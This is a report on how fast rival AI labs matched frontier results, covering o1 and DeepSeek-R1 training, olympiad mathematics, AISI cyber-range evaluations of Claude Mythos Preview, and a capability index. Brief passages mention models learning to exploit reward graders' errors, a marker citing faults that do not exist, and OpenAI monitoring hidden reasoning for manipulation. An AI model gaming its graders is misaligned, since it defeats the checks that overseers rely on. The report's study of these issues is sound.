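By the summer of 2024, several companies had models at about GPT-4o's level. OpenAI moved ahead again on 12 September, when it released o1-preview, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. On 20 January 2025, just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that beat o1-preview on most tests. R1 also roughly matched the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released less than seven weeks earlier.

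### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

A language model solves more problems if it writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. OpenAI improved o1's chains of thought with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful reasoning more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed.

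The gains were largest in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full version of o1 solved 74.4%. OpenAI published all three scores on 12 September but did not release full o1 until 5 December, when it also updated the model's safety documentation (OpenAI, 2024).

OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one showing that it rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and the other that it rose with the time the model spent thinking about each problem. Both use a logarithmic scale for compute, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute. The charts were probably the most useful part of the announcement for rivals, because they showed that the approach worked and kept improving with scale.

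OpenAI did not publish o1's training algorithm, its size or details of its training data. It also hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary the model wrote. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, for example, which would work only if it did not train the reasoning to look acceptable. It did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training. It also cited competitive advantage.

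Outsiders could still work out much about how o1 worked. OpenAI had published o1-preview's reasoning on several difficult problems and named reinforcement learning as the method. *o1 a technical primer* infers that o1 explores alternatives within a single chain of thought, without a separate search algorithm like AlphaGo's. A rival who understood this could leave out the search algorithm, a complicated and expensive part of the design.

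### The first followers

| Model | Developer | Date | Months after o1-preview | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 | No |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 27 November 2024 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | No |

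When DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview, it said the model equalled o1-preview on AIME and MATH. R1-Lite-Preview was an early, smaller model, and unlike o1 it showed users its reasoning. Outsiders who tried it that day largely agreed about the mathematics. In the discussion under *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, one user found it exactly level with o1-preview on high school competition problems but noticeably worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. So within ten weeks of o1-preview's release, DeepSeek had matched it in mathematics, its best-known skill, but not overall.

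Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview followed a week later. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called it "clearly inspired" by o1. Anyone could download and run the 20-gigabyte model. Alibaba reported 50.0% on AIME and 90.6% on MATH, both above o1-preview's scores, but 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, compared with o1-preview's 73.3%. The Decoder reported that the model could also switch languages, get stuck in loops, and struggle with tasks that needed common sense.

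Google first released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as an experimental model. For an update on 21 January 2025, the day after R1 came out, Google reported 73.3% on AIME and 74.2% on GPQA Diamond. Moonshot reported 77.5% on AIME for Kimi k1.5 and published a description of its training method alongside the model. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used no tree search and judged each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same problem. The two companies had arrived at similar methods by the same day, which suggests that a good laboratory could develop the approach once OpenAI had shown that it worked.

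DeepSeek also had a head start, as DeepMind did when GPT-3 came out. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek's researchers published a paper on mathematical reasoning that described the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1. A laboratory with no such work under way would probably have taken longer than four months.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They first built R1-Zero using reinforcement learning alone, then used what they learned to build R1. Both models started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had learned to predict text but not yet to answer questions. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* attributes R1's real improvement over V3 to reinforcement learning, since many of V3's other innovations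 were older.

The training problems had answers that a computer could check. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the correct one. For a programming problem, the system ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for placing its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. Guo and colleagues avoided using a second neural network to grade the reasoning because they had found that a model trained for a long time learns to exploit the grader's errors.

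The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Training adjusts the model's weights to increase the average, over the group, of

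min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits the benefit of raising a good answer's probability. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

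Suppose the model writes 16 answers to each problem, as in DeepSeek's training, and four answers to one problem are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the four correct answers more likely and the 12 wrong ones less likely. If only one answer were correct, it would get 3.87, so a rare correct answer has a larger effect. If all 16 were correct or all were wrong, the rewards would not differ and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

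The main alternative to GRPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually needs a second network of about the same size to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the long version of the paper, explains that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written. In a test on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO used its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore mainly saved memory and tuning effort, and raised the achievable score only slightly.

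R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems and a total of 512 answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its answers also grew longer, although the training did not reward length. The researchers counted words associated with checking work, such as "mistake" and "verify", which became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000.

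Part of the late improvement came simply from allowing longer answers. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both scores and answer lengths jumped.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero could be hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and other tasks that its training had not covered. DeepSeek dealt with this by returning to the base model and training it in four stages:

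1. The researchers collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They took R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained the base model to imitate the result.
2. They ran reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered the model's performance.
3. They used the model from the second stage to write many solutions and kept the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 on subjects such as writing and translation, and they trained the base model on the combined set.
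4. They ran reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpful and harmless answers. A neural network had to judge these qualities, so they used its scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In a longer run the scores kept rising while the model became worse at programming contests.

The later training stages improved the model's mathematics only slightly. Its AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first stage, because the model was imitating a small set of examples, and then recovered to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero's score. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well a model answers general requests, its score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. Most of the mathematical skill needed to match o1-preview therefore came from a single run of reinforcement learning, and much of the remaining work went into making the model pleasant and useful.

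### R1 against o1-preview and full o1

The table combines OpenAI's scores with those in the long version of DeepSeek's paper. Most of the scores for full o1 are from a slightly updated version of the model, and OpenAI (2024) published them on 17 December. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions. The Codeforces row gives estimated contest ratings, and all other figures are percentages.

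| Benchmark | o1-preview | Full o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH | 85.5 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces | 1,258 | 2,061 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.3 | 48.9 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA | 42.4 | 42.6 | 30.3 | 30.1 |

R1 was far ahead of o1-preview in mathematics and competitive programming, and clearly ahead on SWE-bench. It was about level with full o1 on all four tests. The 2024 AIME papers contain 30 problems, so R1's lead of 0.6 percentage points over full o1 is less than a fifth of one problem. On another programming test, Aider Polyglot, full o1 scored 61.7% and R1 scored 53.3%.

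R1 scored below even o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. R1-Zero, whose weights DeepSeek also released, beat o1-preview on every test in the table except SimpleQA. DeepSeek had therefore reached o1-preview's level on GPQA Diamond's science questions, then lost some of that ability while making R1 easier to use. The large gap on SimpleQA probably reflects what the base model learned in pretraining, since training on problems with checkable answers teaches a model few new facts.

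These comparisons are less exact than they look in the table. DeepSeek used the o1 scores reported by OpenAI because its researchers had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China. Each company also estimated Codeforces ratings with its own set of contests and rules. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words or word fragments with a test question, but acknowledged that this would miss reworded questions.

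Users' votes provide some independent support. On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers.

### The $294,000 training cost

DeepSeek estimated that turning the base model into R1 cost $294,000, based on 147,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each.

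| | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total leaves out salaries, the cost of training the base model (about $5.6 million), and the experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model that led DeepSeek to attempt the full run. It is therefore a fair estimate of what someone with DeepSeek's recipe and base model would have paid for computing, but not of what DeepSeek spent to find the recipe.

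Even so, a company that already had a good base model could turn it into a reasoning model for about 5% of what DeepSeek had spent on training V3. The two main runs, on 512 GPUs, took 198 and about 80 hours. Together that is less than 12 days, or less than a tenth of the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. The rest went on work such as building V3, working out the method and preparing the data.

### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

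In January 2025, news reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If it did, the four months between o1 and R1 would partly measure how fast a company can copy a model rather than develop the same ability on its own.

DeepSeek's researchers told their paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), they write that the base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The researchers say they did not intentionally include any such answers in the final phase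 of that training.

Outsiders cannot check whether DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, because DeepSeek has not published the training data. A commentary described in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* faults DeepSeek's Nature paper for describing the data opaquely and for being hard to reproduce. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure. But he thought other laboratories' attempts at replication showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, which makes it less likely that DeepSeek copied that reasoning directly, though a rival could still have trained on o1's answers.

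### The small reproductions

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its method, but not its full training data or training code. Several groups tried to rebuild parts of the system within weeks:

- TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared four days after R1. They applied the R1-Zero method to a model with three billion parameters and a number puzzle called Countdown, for less than $30 of computing. The model learned to check its attempts and try again, but only on this narrow kind of task.
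- s1, from a team led by researchers at Stanford, followed at the end of January. They used no reinforcement learning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and made it think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. It scored 56.7% on AIME, more than o1-preview, and reproduced the rise in accuracy with thinking time.
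- DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, came out in March. The team ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and published the code and data. With plain GRPO they got only 30% on AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. After four changes to the algorithm they reached 50% in half as many steps.
- Open-R1 was Hugging Face's attempt to rebuild the missing data and code. By May it had published 350,000 examples of R1's reasoning, and a seven-billion-parameter model trained on them that matched one of the small models DeepSeek had made from R1's outputs.

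None of these groups trained a model of R1's size from a base model, so none strictly replicated R1. TinyZero and DAPO are the most relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's outputs, because both used reinforcement learning to produce long, self-correcting reasoning without giving their models another model's reasoning to imitate. Their base models' training data could still have included such reasoning from the web. DAPO's first result suggests that DeepSeek's paper left out important details.

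Alibaba came closest to matching R1 itself. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, reported that Alibaba released a finished version of QwQ on 5 March, 44 days after R1, and that the company described its performance as comparable to R1's. QwQ-32B has a twentieth as many parameters as R1, but the two models do a similar amount of computation per token because R1, like V3, uses only a small share of its parameters for each one. *Compact Reasoning* also describes a similar training method, beginning with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming.

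### Catch-up intervals from one to eight months

| OpenAI's result | Rival's result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview released, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, in mathematics only | 2.3 months |
| o1-preview released, 12 September 2024 | R1, on most tests | 4.3 months |
| o1-preview released, 12 September 2024 | May 2025 revision of R1, with GPQA included | 8.5 months |
| Full o1 released, 5 December 2024 | R1, on most tests | 1.5 months |
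| Full o1 updated, 17 December 2024 | R1, on most tests | 1.1 months |
| Full o1 released, 5 December 2024 | May 2025 revision of R1, with GPQA included | 5.7 months |

DeepSeek revised R1 on 28 May 2025 and reported that the new version scored 81.0% on GPQA Diamond, well above both versions of o1. The two intervals that end with this revision apply only if a single DeepSeek model must match o1 on all of these science and mathematics tests. They are longer than the time the first rival took to reach o1-preview's GPQA score, which R1-Zero and the updated Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had both reached in January.

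The intervals of less than two months are misleading in the other direction, because they start when OpenAI released full o1. OpenAI had already announced the model and many of its scores on 12 September. R1 matched full o1 in mathematics and programming 4.3 months after that announcement, the same time it took to match o1-preview. DeepSeek was also showing users an early version of R1 two weeks before full o1 came out, so R1 cannot have been a response to that release. Four months is the best single figure for how long a well-prepared rival needed after OpenAI had shown what was possible. It does not measure OpenAI's whole lead, because OpenAI had been working on these models before it announced them.

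OpenAI had also announced a newer model, o3, a month before R1 appeared. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* gives OpenAI's own scores for o3: 96.7% on AIME, 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and a Codeforces rating of 2,727. The GPQA Diamond score was 16 points higher than R1's. R1's May revision, five months after the o3 announcement, scored 91.4% on AIME by DeepSeek's figures and was still behind o3's announced scores on both AIME and GPQA Diamond.

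## Mathematics and cybersecurity results of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek trained R1 on problems whose answers a computer could check. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students, asks for written proofs, which somebody has to mark. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. About 8% of them win gold medals.

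### Two gold-medal scores in one week

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind (formed when DeepMind merged with another Google laboratory in 2023) reached the silver-medal standard with 28 points. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, AI systems from two companies solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary language and within the time allowed to students.

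OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said the company's experimental model had worked without tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google DeepMind followed on 21 July with a version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that explores several possible solutions at once. Both models scored 35 points out of 42. Both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth (Willison, 2025).

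Three former IMO medallists marked each of OpenAI's proofs independently and then had to agree on the score, while the IMO's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs using the same criteria as for students. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that nobody could verify OpenAI's medal because the company had not followed the official marking guidelines, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* The objection has some force because OpenAI's score of 35 was the lowest that earned gold that year, and losing one point would have meant silver. However, OpenAI posted its proofs for anyone to check.

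The IMO's approval of Google's entry was also limited. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) write that the IMO confirmed the answers but did not validate the model or the process that produced them. Google had trained the model on extra theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. For both companies, outsiders have to trust the developer's account of how the model worked.

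The two announcements, made two days apart, are a clear case of what Cottier calls multiple discovery, because neither company could have built its model in response to the other's announcement. The interval is therefore almost no evidence of how quickly rivals catch up.

Outsiders soon got similar results from models that were already on sale. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, wrote a program that prompts a model to solve a problem, check the solution for errors and revise it. They first posted the work in July 2025, and by October they had solved five problems with each of three models. Without the program, the best of 32 attempts at each problem gave much lower scores of 38.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 31.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21.4% for xAI's Grok-4. GPT-5 came out after the Olympiad and might have been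 trained on solutions, but the other two models were already out. xAI therefore had a model in July that could reach a gold-medal score with Huang and Yang's program.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

The first open-weight model at this level seems to have been DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, four months after the Olympiad. OpenAI and Google had described their methods only in general terms, so DeepSeek had to work out for itself how to reward a good proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that R1's training method was not enough because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check.

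They first trained a model to mark proofs. Mathematicians gave each sample proof a score s of 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The marker predicted a score s′ and received a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|.

A marker trained only this way could give a bad proof the right score while citing faults that did not exist. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real, and made the marker's reward also depend on the result of that check.

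The model that writes the proofs also has to mark its own work. If it follows the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z.

R_Y is the marker's score for the proof. R_Z depends on how accurately the model scored its own proof and whether its criticisms were sound. If the proof has a fatal flaw, R_Y is 0, and the model gets no reward for describing the proof as perfect but up to 0.24 for correctly pointing out the flaw. The reward is 1 for a complete proof that the model recognises as complete. The model therefore learns to look for its own mistakes, and it can keep revising a proof until it finds no more.

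For each Olympiad problem, DeepSeek started with 64 proofs and graded every proof 64 times. In each round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the criticisms from grading, and generated 512 revisions. It allowed up to 16 rounds, or roughly 8,000 proofs per problem.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 July 2025 | 21 July 2025 | November 2025 |
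| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Who marked the proofs | Three former medallists | IMO coordinators | Unnamed mathematical experts |
| Limit on the work | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | The exam's 4.5-hour limit | 16 rounds of revision |
| Solutions online beforehand | No | No | For about four months |
| Access to the model | None at the time | Selected testers first | Anyone can download it |

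DeepSeek's evidence is the weakest of the three. As far as the paper shows, its experts knew whose proofs they were marking, and the model could have seen the solutions in its training data. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90, but those solutions were even older. On a set of 60 olympiad-style problems compiled by a DeepMind team, DeepSeek's experts scored it above Google's Olympiad model on the easier half and described it as competitive on the harder half. DeepSeek probably reached about the same level, perhaps with far more computing per problem. Its four-month interval is about the same as that between o1-preview and R1.

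### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the same cybersecurity tests on models from different companies, so it is easier to tell when a rival matches this result than most others.

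One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on a set of shorter expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

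OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. AISI published that result between 28 April and 5 May, three to four weeks after Anthropic's announcement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the two models were also close on its six longest individual tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and did the same on the sixth after AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

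Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. But GPT-5.5 was clearly in the same class. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics used this parity to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. However, the fact that a rival caught up three weeks later does not show that the original step was small, and AISI counts both models' gains among the largest it has seen.

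As with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the short interval reflects parallel work. It also applies only to the Mythos Preview of early April. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had beaten before, in three of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, dates AISI's post to 13 May, which means Anthropic was ahead again within about two weeks of the news that OpenAI had caught up.

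### Chinese models and Mythos Preview

Several Chinese companies have released strong models since April 2026, but AISI has published results on The Last Ones for only some of them.

| Model | Released | Attempts that finished | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
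| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview's announcement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests of the model by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, but the average number of steps completed is a better guide because it uses all ten attempts. By that measure, Kimi K3 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and five steps short of Mythos Preview. The best American models had by then reached an average of 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 was even further behind on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It reached the most serious level on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on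 an average of 20.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched by mid-August, is the strongest candidate for a match. Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's researchers likened its abilities to those of Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that models of similar capability had "now arrived". Anthropic had little reason to praise a competitor, but it was arguing that Z.ai had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, which is a stronger argument if the model is powerful.

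Other evaluators' scores for GLM-5.3 conflict. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would predate Mythos Preview. AISI's list of publications on 25 November included no test of GLM-5.3, so nobody outside the institute can compare it with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the tests those models took.

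When Moonshot introduced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October, it said it had removed cybersecurity material from the training data. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of cyber capability. In ordinary programming, the model was close to the leaders. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is well behind Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, Moonshot's decision to limit that capability may be part of the reason.

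By 5 December 2026, eight months after the announcement, no Chinese or open-weight model had publicly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests.

### OpenAI's manuscripts and Google DeepMind's theorems

In the autumn of 2026, two companies published AI results on research problems, which are not guaranteed to have a solution that anyone can find. Olympiad organisers, by contrast, choose problems with known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours.

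On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt for each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

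Eight weeks later, on 2 December, Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory. One proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which dates from the 1980s and predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. A class group measures how far a number system departs from the rule that every whole number splits into primes in only one way. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), from the outlet Radar Digital, reports that a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4. A computer checked the main theorems.

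Google DeepMind's achievement does not match OpenAI's. OpenAI showed that one model could make progress on hundreds of problems with very little human help. Google DeepMind showed that its agents could prove a hard theorem with a specialist directing them, but not how they would do alone on 4,000 problems. The manuscripts also do not show that OpenAI's model could have proved Google DeepMind's theorem. The two companies may well be at a similar level, but these results cannot establish it.

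Research results are also harder to match than benchmark scores, because only one developer can be the first to solve a problem. Once OpenAI has published a proof, a rival's model may have had access to it. A fair comparison would need a new set of unsolved problems, with the same prompts and a similar amount of computing for each model. Only the two companies could have arranged this, because outsiders could not run the models they used.

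### Results that no rival has matched

The table separates matches by another leading closed laboratory from matches by open-weight models, whose developers usually have less money and computing power. It also includes IsoDDE, Isomorphic Labs' drug-design engine. Elapsed times run to 5 December 2026.

| Result | Start date | Another closed laboratory | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad | 19 July 2025 | 2 days (Google DeepMind) | 4 months (DeepSeekMath-V2) |
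| IsoDDE, across its whole range | 10 February 2026 | None known after almost 10 months | None after almost 10 months |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 7 April 2026 | 3 to 4 weeks (GPT-5.5) | None shown after 8 months |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | None known after 2 months | None known after 2 months |
| Google DeepMind's Cohen–Lenstra proof | 2 December 2026 | None known after 3 days | None known after 3 days |

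The elapsed times are minimums, though in most cases a rival may already have matched the result without anyone measuring it. If AISI published a test showing that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, the true interval might be little more than four months. If GLM-5.3 fell short, open-weight developers would already have taken at least twice as long as they took to match the Olympiad result. The two mathematics results from the autumn are too recent to indicate a lasting lead. IsoDDE has gone unmatched the longest, and it is the only one of the five from a specialised field in which few companies compete.

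## Measurements of the gap on public benchmarks

Each case so far involves one result and its own set of tests, so the intervals are hard to compare. Several analysts have instead placed many models on a single scale and measured how far the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed one. Their estimates for 2026 range from about one to six months, mostly because they use different scales and different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

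### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can compare models only within a limited range of ability, because two weak models may both score zero on a very hard test and two strong ones may both get nearly everything right on an easy one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked many benchmarks to cover a much wider range. Their method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams, is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

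The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 above that difficulty, so α(C − D) on WeirdML is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, which gives an expected score of 59%.

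| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do so on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability near 145, while WeirdML can compare models that are further apart.

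Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models share benchmarks with each of them. Ho and colleagues fitted their first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index now uses more than 50 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

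Frontier models' scores on the index have risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

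A single number cannot show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. A follower that is four months behind on the index may therefore be level in programming and much further behind in another field.

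### Epoch AI's estimates of three and four months

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been 3.5 months behind the frontier on average since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average difference in score was seven points. In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the analysis for 1 January to 28 May of that year and found a gap of four months and eight points, about the difference in score between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If five points still corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could.

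The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened. Four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval, and the two studies averaged in different ways. The October study averaged over levels of capability that both groups had reached, so it left out the gaps that open-weight models had not yet closed, which tends to make the average too short. The May study averaged over days, so the gap grew each day that open-weight developers released nothing better.

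The gap also varies widely around its average. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only a month older. OpenAI reopened the gap that September with o1-mini, a small reasoning model released alongside o1-preview.

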